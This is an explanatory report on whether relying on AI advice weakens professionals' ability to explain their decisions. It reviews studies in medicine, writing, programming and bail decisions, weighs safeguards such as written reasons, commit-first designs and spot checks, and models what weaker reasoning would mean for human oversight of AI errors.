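Nobody seems to have tested the reasons professionals give for their decisions before and after a period of using AI, with a comparison group that worked without it. The Chinese lender could have run a similar study of whether its loan officers still knew how to assess a borrower, by testing the same people in 2020 and 2023. It would also have needed to test officers who assessed borrowers by hand throughout, since people's work can change over three years for many reasons.

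### A test with the AI switched off

Researchers could test in a hospital whether doctors can still explain their decisions after losing AI advice. They would first ask doctors to work through several cases without AI, and score the findings each doctor cites for and against each diagnosis. A randomly chosen half of the doctors would then work with AI advice for a year, and the rest without it. Finally, all the doctors would work without AI on new cases of the same difficulty, and the researchers would score their reasons again. The doctors would also need enough time and a motive to explain themselves fully.

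The invented results below use the 12 marks for findings from the structured reflection grid.

| Group | Before | A year later, AI off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who used AI | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Specialists who did not | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Trainees who used AI | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Trainees who did not | 4 | 9 | +5 |

The specialists who used AI got worse, which is deskilling. The trainees who used it improved but ended up three marks behind the trainees who had no AI, which is never-skilling. A hospital that tested only the trainees who used AI would miss this gap and conclude that they were learning well.

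A further test after a few weeks of unaided work would show whether the specialists had lost a skill or were merely rusty.

Existing research leaves out most of these steps. De Jong (2026) observes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, and the few longer ones measure trust and reliance, not whether people can still reason independently. Sánchez searched the medical literature in mid-2026 and found only one study with direct evidence of what happens to doctors' unaided skills.

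### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the system was on or off.

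*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after an AI system was introduced. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Healthcare in Europe quotes a linked commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

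The study was observational and had no comparison centres that never installed the AI. The number of colonoscopies in the study also nearly doubled after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of their looking, so they could not rule out that busier doctors had hurried.

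On the days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had managed without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had got worse and the AI was making up part of the loss. If so, the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill. But the later detection rates, with and without AI, would also be low if the later patients had fewer growths to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

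Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They were still using the system on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may look less carefully on a day without one, but might recover within a week if the system were permanently removed. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, three of the original researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials.

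The study also measured what doctors noticed, not what they could explain. An endoscopist who misses a small growth might still explain very well why it should be removed once someone points it out. The result makes a similar decline in reason-giving more plausible, but it is not evidence of one.

### What people could say after using AI

Experiments outside medicine have come closer to testing whether people can give reasons. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote short essays in three sessions over four months. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third worked without either. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, most participants were students at Boston-area universities, and each essay had a 20-minute limit.

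PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* reports that after the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. By the third session, that share of the ChatGPT group had fallen to a third. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, with former ChatGPT users writing unaided and people who had written unaided using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity in some bands of brain activity, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of under-engagement.

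People who can't quote a sentence they never composed have not necessarily lost an ability, and they may remember the argument well. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) doubt that reciting a sentence shows understanding. They point out that the researchers asked participants about their argumentation, which would have been a better measure, but did not report the answers. They also calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people, and find that the paper gives two contradictory descriptions of the quoting results from the fourth session. The search engine group did as well at quoting as the group with no tools, which does not fit well with the idea that any outside help builds up what Kosmyna and colleagues call cognitive debt.

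Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested something closer to giving reasons. In their experiments, people learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it for someone else. Their abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Those who learned from AI developed shallower knowledge than those who used web links. In one experiment, 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from rated the advice written after AI searches as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

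In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, the researchers explain that the effect remained when both groups saw the same facts, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to the AI summaries containing less. It also remained when ChatGPT supplied links to its sources, though only about a quarter of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on one, as Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports.

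These experiments are good evidence that people who gather and combine information themselves have more to say about it afterwards. They are weaker evidence about ability, because people who had used AI also cared less about the advice they gave, so some may have known more than they wrote. Everyone was also learning something new in a single session, so nobody lost an existing skill.

### Programmers questioned about their code

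Programmers often have to explain why code works or fails, and researchers can check these explanations. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

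The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on the questions about errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the AI.

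Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
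| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

Half of these people did about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more motivated or more able. The instructions also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encourages people to hand the work to the AI.

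In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students about code they had just submitted as their own. The students had each built a simple web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. None of the students knew beforehand that they would be questioned.

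The agent users built better games but understood them less well. They were worse at recognising which elements their code contained and at identifying what a particular piece of code was for. They were not clearly worse at predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of code they were shown.

That exception matters because a colleague might also change the case to test whether a doctor understands a reason she took from an AI. The agent users may have worked out the answer on the spot by reading the code, even though they had not written it. If so, they knew their own work less well but could still reason about it. The questions were multiple choice, which is easier than explaining code from scratch, so the study may understate how much the agent users would have struggled to give an explanation.

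Both programming studies tested what people understood without AI, but only immediately after they had used it, and neither tested the same skill beforehand. The results show what people failed to learn in about an hour, but not whether months of working with AI would make an experienced programmer less able to explain code.

### Experts and trainees

A specialist who starts using AI after 20 years of practice can draw on thousands of cases handled without it, while a trainee who starts with AI may never build up that experience. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) summarises accounts in which both also get fewer chances to have their mistakes corrected. Medical educators also worry about mis-skilling, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines as acquiring a flawed ability that looks like real learning.

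Tsim and colleagues mention a possible clinical example of never-skilling. A doctor in the second year of specialist training submitted an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail, then struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. This is a single anecdote, and a tired trainee might struggle to defend a note she had written herself, but it bears more directly on the ability to give reasons than most of the experiments do.

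*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Teng and colleagues ran with 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, with no AI, with accurate AI explanations, or with explanations that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The accurate explanations did not improve diagnosis, although the researchers had verified them carefully. The wrong ones made diagnosis significantly worse than having no AI, and students who read them tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right.

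Some reviews cite this trial as evidence of mis-skilling, but the students had the explanations while they answered, so it shows only that wrong explanations mislead beginners. The experiment on architectural styles is better evidence that the false reasoning stays with people, because it tested them after the explanations were removed.

The evidence of reduced learning is clearer for school pupils. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with GPT-4 solved more practice problems than a control group, but did worse than that group once they no longer had it. The trainees in the invented hospital study likewise seemed to be doing well until someone compared them with students who had practised alone.

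Few such comparisons exist for doctors. AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* reports little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling. It also describes a Danish study in which AI raised the detection rate of experienced endoscopists by more than 12% but did not significantly help inexperienced ones. That study measured performance with AI available. It suggests that doctors need some skill of their own to benefit from the advice, so never developing that skill would be harmful even in a hospital where the AI never fails.

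### Which skills fade first

Psychologists studied how skills decay long before AI advice became common. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of several dozen studies in which people stopped using a skill and took a test later. People lost more the longer they went without practice, and after a year the average loss was very large. They lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. Giving reasons for a diagnosis is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so on this evidence the ability to do it should fade faster than a surgeon's handling of instruments.

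Airline pilots are a closer comparison, since they spend most of each flight supervising automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation was available. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand well, though many of them rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising when an instrument had failed. Pilots who kept their minds on the flight while the automation was flying tended to do better at these tasks.

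Casner's team had not tested the pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so their study has the same gap as the others. It is also not settled that manual skills survive. In their reply about the colonoscopy study, Budzyń and two colleagues cite aviation research in which heavy automation had diminished those skills. Airlines don't rely on pilots to maintain their skills on their own. Pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, according to AAMCNews.

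A doctor with AI advice also differs from someone who has stopped practising a skill altogether. She still gets some practice by examining patients, reading the system's reasoning and sometimes disagreeing with it. But she may no longer practise listing the possible diagnoses herself, starting from the symptoms. If doctors are like the pilots, she could remain good at examining patients and reading scans for years while finding it harder to say what else might explain a fever, and her colleagues would have little reason to notice.

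### When people keep what AI taught them

When people can't do a task after the AI is taken away, sometimes they couldn't do it before either. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. Their own skills were roughly the same as before they used the AI.

In other studies, people kept some of what they had learned. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) describes tutors, designed by an AI method, that teach people to plan. The learner had to find the best route through a network of hidden rewards, and paid a small fee each time she revealed one. After each move, the tutor praised her if she had followed the best strategy and otherwise made her wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. People who trained this way later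 planned better in a different environment. Becker and colleagues distinguish such tutors, which are meant to become unnecessary, from decision aids that stay on the screen while people decide. Most AI advice at work is of the second kind. Becker and colleagues also warn that training on simple tasks seldom carries over to complicated real ones.

Some evidence from programming is also reassuring. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 that found access to a code generator did not harm learning. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed engineers at two points in time, some said that AI had helped them understand unfamiliar code, and one felt it had given them "a level up on understanding new concepts". Ong and colleagues surveyed 372 senior medical students over 12 months of hospital placements, where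 they used AI under the supervision of experienced doctors. Students who engaged with it more later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and a student who feels more critical may not be any better at defending a diagnosis.

De Jong cites research that followed chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that some improved while others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it. Chess players have usually already chosen their moves when they get AI feedback, so it is more like a teacher's corrections than a diagnosis a doctor sees before examining the patient.

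Whether AI use weakens reasoning probably depends on what the AI supplies and when, so asking about AI use in general may be the wrong approach. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that current measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding skill formation across society, because records of AI use capture tasks and outputs but not what people can do alone. Fan proposes linking these records, with users' consent, to independent tests of ability, and randomly varying whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. In a hospital, for example, one group of trainees could receive a diagnosis from the AI, while another received only comments on a diagnosis they had already written down. After a year, both groups would explain a new case to a senior doctor without the AI.

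## Whether requiring written reasons helps

Hospitals, courts and lenders are adopting AI without waiting for a year-long study of this kind. One easy precaution is to require people to write down why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

Suppose the hospital treating the breathless patient adopts this rule. The doctor can no longer accept "pulmonary embolism" with a click, so she has a little more time to doubt it. To fill in the box, she has to look for findings that support a clot, and she may notice that she can't explain the fever. A senior doctor can also question her reasons the next day.

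The rule could also achieve very little. She might write "clinically consistent" every time, a phrase that fits any patient. She might look only for findings that fit a clot, because the AI has already suggested one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. Or she could ask the AI to write the justification, and the hospital would have a detailed record of reasoning she never did.

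### An experiment with flawed suggestions

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested such a rule in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited a false or misapplied theory with invented references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one put the main hypothesis after a long background section. A note warned all students that AI content can include mistakes.

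The main comparison covers 129 students. Of these, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

On average, students accepted about 2.6 of the four flawed suggestions when they did not have to give reasons and 1.6 when they did, and they accepted each of the four less often. They accepted sound suggestions slightly more often when they had to give reasons. This rise was not statistically significant, but it counts against the idea that requiring reasons just made students suspicious of every suggestion. The share who accepted all eight suggestions fell, but this change was not quite significant either.

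A third group first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, much as commercial writing tools ask users to do. Of these students, 32% accepted them all, almost the same share as among students who decided on each suggestion separately. Tao and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons helps, but merely adding clicks doesn't.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the decision. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. Asking for reasons may also have hinted to students that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues propose adding a group of students who write just as much, but not about whether the suggestions are good.

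Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see. If only one suggestion in fifty were bad, people would have to justify 49 good ones for each mistake the rule might help them catch, and they could easily stop thinking about what they wrote.

### What the students wrote

Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were only a few words long, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students relied on a general rule. One who accepted the false theory wrote, "extra evidence always nice". Students who agreed to move their hypothesis often repeated the AI's claim that the text would flow better, without asking whether the new structure suited a proposal.

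Reasons for rejecting suggestions could be just as vague. Some students rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same reason, "Not really necessary." Those decisions were correct, but the students may not have noticed any of the flaws.

The false theory is the clearest example of students making a correct decision for a poor reason. Of the students who rejected it, 24 said the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it, and 18 of those 24 gave no other reason. One student asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" A student who reasons this way might also reject a real theory that challenges her argument. Students questioned whether the theory was true in only 14 responses. One wrote that it "cannot be verified and the journal name itself sounds fabricated".

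So the rule clearly improved students' decisions, but many of their reasons were weak. Students wrote all of these reasons with assistance, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether they became any better at judging a proposal alone. The researchers suspect that the rule mainly helps people who already know the subject, since some students who caught the false theory drew on what they knew about learning. The activity was anonymous, so the researchers could not check this against what each student knew beforehand.

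### Answering for the process or the outcome

The students' reasons were anonymous and ungraded, so they had little cause to worry about defending them. People may take more care if they expect someone to question them. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others.

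In a 1998 simulator study, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. In *Check the box!*, participants who expected questions about their hiring choices felt more responsible but did not check significantly more. Telling people they are accountable seems to be a weak substitute for a habit of checking.

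It also matters whether people are accountable for their process or only for the outcome. If the doctor is accountable for her process, she has to show how she reached her diagnosis and why she ruled out pneumonia, even if she is right that the patient has a clot. When only the outcome counts, her safest course may be to copy an AI that is usually right, and she would then get little practice at giving reasons.

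In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who learn that they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have done.

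New Jersey's rule requires judges to explain their decision only when they depart from the recommendation, which hints that they are expected to follow it. Similarly, a doctor can probably guess that a hospital that has just bought an AI system would like her to use it.

Making people answer for their methods rather than their results does not always make them more accurate. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) found that forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Forecasters also find out whether they were right, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

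### Committing to an answer first

A commit-first rule would make the doctor record her own diagnosis and reasons before the AI shows its answer.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs, in which people either waited for the AI's advice or had to ask for it. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing advice and an explanation straight away, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

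De Jong explains that the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. De Jong's own research found that people engaged with such designs when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. A commit-first rule may therefore help least when a doctor is facing a kind of case she never learned to reason about.

Most of these designs are for people choosing between right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have paid less attention to people who use AI to produce text, as judges do when they draft rulings. A judge could still write down her decision and main reasons before asking the AI for a draft, then compare the draft with her notes.

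In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before using AI did not raise doctors' final scores, but requiring people to answer first might still protect their skills. The essay experiment by Liu and colleagues offers some short-term evidence of this. People who outlined their argument before using AI did no worse alone afterwards than people who had no AI.

Over months, a prompt to reflect may stop working. De Jong compares it to a warning people have seen so often that they dismiss it automatically. A professional who reflects only when the software prompts her may also come to need the prompt. If so, taking the software away would remove both its advice and her usual cue to question it.

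### Written reasons for bail

*Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) proposes that US judges give written reasons whenever they do more than release a defendant on a promise to return. The requirement would cover decisions that follow a risk score as well as those that reject it, though the proposal is not specifically about AI. Massachusetts law lists 15 factors for judges to consider when setting bail, and they can hardly consider them all in a hearing of a minute or two. Smith argues that writing would make judges consider such factors and would leave a record that others could review.

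Smith requires no written reasons for release on a promise to return, so as to make it the quicker option for a busy court. This may be good policy, but it makes the effect on reasoning harder to judge. If judges detained fewer people under the rule, they might be thinking harder or merely avoiding paperwork.

Similar duties have had mixed results. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to document their reasons for overriding a presumption of release, and some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Smith also cites a study of US securities lawsuits in which judges made a set of legally required findings in only about 13.5% of cases.

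The evidence from Illinois is more encouraging. The state abolished cash bail and now requires judges who detain someone to explain in writing, using the facts of the case, why less restrictive conditions would not be enough. Judges began giving more specific explanations, and in some places the median hearing length rose from four minutes to sixteen. But the state changed much more than this requirement, so the requirement may not account for all of the improvement.

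The main objection to requiring written reasons is the extra time. In 2018, a federal appeals court refused to make Harris County write opinions for people arrested on minor charges, which the court estimated would mean 50,000 opinions a year. If each took 12 minutes, which is how much longer the Illinois hearings became, the total would be 10,000 hours a year, or the work of about five or six full-time staff. Smith replies that the burden is so heavy because the system prosecutes more people than it can treat properly. That may be right, but courts would still have to find the extra hours.

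Smith suggests discouraging stock phrases by requiring judges to mention the facts of each case and auditing their reasons for repeated wording. Smith's strongest suggestion is that a reviewing judge consider only the written reasons, and release the defendant if those reasons are too vague. Judges would then have something to lose by writing a few empty words, unlike Tao and colleagues' students. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court approved an optional checklist for bail decisions in October 2025. Filling in a checklist is quicker than writing reasons, but Smith thinks it requires less deliberation.

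These safeguards would do little against reasons written by AI. A language model can mention a defendant's job, his missed hearing and his sister's address, and use different wording in every case. An audit for repeated phrases would not reveal a problem, even if the judge had not thought about any of those facts.

### Explaining a paper on camera

Researchers in theoretical computer science face the same problem with papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, has adopted a rule for 2027 that tests authors' understanding in another way. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference.

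STOC's *Author Video Instructions* therefore require a 20-to-30-minute video for each paper, in which at least one author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, but a human author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The size of the conference helps explain why watching the videos is optional. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Having one programme committee member watch each video in full would take 555 to 830 hours in total, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 members. The rule may work mainly by discouraging submissions from people who know they couldn't give the talk.

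In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports the check on understanding and welcomes the extra effort it demands. He expects some authors to read AI-written scripts, but thinks viewers will usually be able to tell. He also worries that reviewers will judge non-native English speakers unfairly.

A recorded talk is better evidence of understanding than a paper, but authors can rehearse it, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand much less. STOC's *Call for Papers* describes the new policies as experiments, but they apply to everyone and STOC introduced several at once, so even if the talks in June 2027 are excellent, it will be hard to tell how much the videos contributed.

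### Questions, spot checks and practice without AI

Live questioning is harder to prepare for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by theory faculty about hiring in the age of AI, which recommends that departments consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. They could do this in a longer technical interview or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board. An interviewer could then change one assumption in a theorem and ask whether the proof still holds, much as a senior doctor might ask about the same patient with a different operation date.

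Fortnow also expects authors to word their disclosures about AI carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once departments use those disclosures to judge candidates. Doctors would have the same incentive if a hospital rewarded notes that seemed to show independent thought. Spoken answers to questions are harder to fake, although questioning favours people who speak confidently.

A hospital could question doctors about a random sample of their decisions, since it can't question them about every one. Suppose a doctor handles 1,000 cases a year with AI advice, and a colleague picks 20 at random, hides the AI's output and questions her for ten minutes about each. That would take 200 minutes a year for each of them, or 400 in total. Writing a 30-second justification for every case would take her 500 minutes. If she didn't know which cases would be picked, she would have a reason to understand all of them.

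Spot checks could also include cases that the doctor works through without AI. If AI advice improves care, withholding it in real patients' cases may be hard to defend, so the hospital could use old cases with known outcomes. The hospital would learn whether she can still reason alone, and she would get some practice.

Airlines provide the best-known example of practice as a safeguard. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. But in Casner's simulator study, pilots' manual control had declined less than the thinking that goes with it. If doctors are similar, practice should include making a differential diagnosis and defending it, as well as reading scans or examining patients.

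It is unclear how much practice would be enough. The Polish endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much practice did not prevent it. Practice with feedback might help more, because a doctor who misses a growth during a routine colonoscopy may never find out.

### What each safeguard costs

Time is the main cost of most of these safeguards. The table lists the available figures and the state of the evidence.

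| Safeguard | Time needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each decision | About 20 extra seconds per suggestion for Tao and colleagues' students | Tested once on students, with better decisions but often weak reasons |
| Accountability to a questioner | Depends on how often questioning happens | Tested on decisions, with mixed results |
| Own answer before the AI's | Time to work through each case | Tested on decisions, and briefly on unaided essays |
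| Written reasons for bail | Perhaps 12 minutes per case | Proposed, with partial versions in some states |
| Author's video | 20 to 30 minutes, plus preparation | In use for STOC 2027, with no results yet |
| Random questioning without AI | 400 minutes a year in the invented hospital | Proposed |
| Regular practice without AI | Depends on the programme | Established in aviation, untested for doctors' or judges' reasons |

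Courses like the one for judges using JudgeGPT could accompany any of these. But employers often buy AI to save time, and de Jong points out that a tool that slows people down is hard to justify where managers measure speed. A rival product that gives the same advice without requiring reasons will look more efficient, at least until someone tests whether its users can explain their decisions.

An employer could save time by asking for reasons only when someone rejects the AI's advice, but that would make agreeing the easier choice. A random sample of all decisions would avoid this for about the same amount of work, as long as people had to commit to their reasons before they knew whether a case was in the sample.

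## How weaker reason-giving would affect oversight of AI over time

A hospital that questions its doctors about a random sample of cases would learn whether they can still explain their decisions. This matters beyond those cases because the hospital relies on the same doctors to notice when the AI goes wrong and get it corrected.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a weakness in this kind of arrangement, which she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the routine running of a plant and leave a human operator to monitor it and take over when something unusual happens. But the operator used to stay skilled by doing the routine work. Without it, she gets out of practice and is less aware of what the plant is doing, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. More capable automation makes this worse because it leaves her less to do.

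The industrial operator described in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" mainly had to act when something went wrong. People who oversee AI advice often have to convince someone else as well, so they can notice a problem and still fail to get it corrected because they can't explain it well enough.

### Where oversight needs stated reasons

Suppose a software update makes the hospital's AI ignore surgery from the past month, so it now suggests pneumonia for the breathless patient. The doctor senses that pneumonia doesn't fit. If she can order a scan for a clot without anyone's approval, she doesn't have to explain her doubt.

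A clinician who rejects an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia needs a reason as soon as anyone else is involved. If a radiologist has to approve the scan she wants, "the patient had a knee operation three weeks ago" is more likely to persuade him than "it doesn't look like pneumonia". If she reports the mistake, the hospital's software team will learn much more from "it missed a recent operation" than from a note that the AI was wrong. A trainee who watches her reject the advice will learn that the AI makes mistakes, but not how to spot the next one unless she tells him what she saw.

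*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into similar steps, in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. It also describes layers of oversight, in which a radiologist corrects an AI-written report in real time, developers retrain the system after seeing a pattern of errors, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. Its template for organisations includes recording the rationale for decisions so that others can audit them. Reasons seem at least as important for communication between layers as for audits, because the developers never met the patient and may have only the doctor's report.

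The table lists five steps of oversight and the evidence that AI use weakens people's ability to carry them out.

| Step | Does it need a stated reason? | Evidence of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | No | Measured often with AI at hand, and suggested by the colonoscopy study for work without it |
| Saying what is wrong | Yes | Some evidence from students and programmers, but no before-and-after tests of professionals |
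| Persuading someone to reverse it | Usually | Inferred |
| Correcting the system | Yes, unless later outcomes reveal the fault | Inferred |
| Training the next overseers | Yes | Inferred |

### What happens to 10,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical example of how these losses could combine, an AI makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 (4%) are wrong. Reviewers notice 240 of the errors (60%) and can give a reason for rejecting 192 of those (80%). If they must give a reason to get a recommendation reversed, they correct 192 errors and leave 208.

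Now suppose both shares fall to 40% after some years of working with the AI. Reviewers notice 160 errors and can explain 64 of them, so 336 remain. In this case, weaker reason-giving reduces corrections more than the decline in noticing errors does. Reviewers would have corrected 96 errors if only their ability to explain errors had declined, and 128 if only their ability to notice them had.

| AI's error rate | Errors made | Left by strong reviewers | Left by weak reviewers |
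|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 104 | 168 |
| 4% | 400 | 208 | 336 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 520 | 840 |

The AI may well improve over the same years. If its error rate halves to 2%, the weak reviewers leave 168 errors uncorrected, fewer than the 208 that strong reviewers left at the start. A hospital that tracked only the mistakes reaching patients would see an improvement as long as the AI's error rate stayed below about 2.5%. Reviewers would also correct 32 recommendations instead of 192, and a manager could easily attribute the drop to the better AI. If a faulty update or an unfamiliar group of patients then pushed the error rate up to 10%, the weak reviewers would leave 840 errors uncorrected, compared with 520 for strong ones.

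The example ignores sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject. It also assumes that reviewers notice the same share of errors whatever the AI's error rate. In practice, they might become more alert if the AI suddenly started making many more mistakes, or miss a larger share when mistakes are rare.

A manager could plant errors in the AI's recommendations to help tell whether reviewers are catching fewer errors because the AI has improved or because they have become worse at reviewing. She would know how many planted errors there were to find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. To test reason-giving as well, the manager could ask reviewers who catch a planted error to explain what is wrong with the recommendation.

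Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also argue that good AI performance hides a loss of understanding. They propose that overseers must retain at least three abilities: testing whether an output is more than plausible, rebuilding the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognising when a case should go to someone else. The second is close to unaided reason-giving. Lin and colleagues want doctors to be able to construct a differential diagnosis and detect contradictions, though they don't require doctors to diagnose patients without AI.

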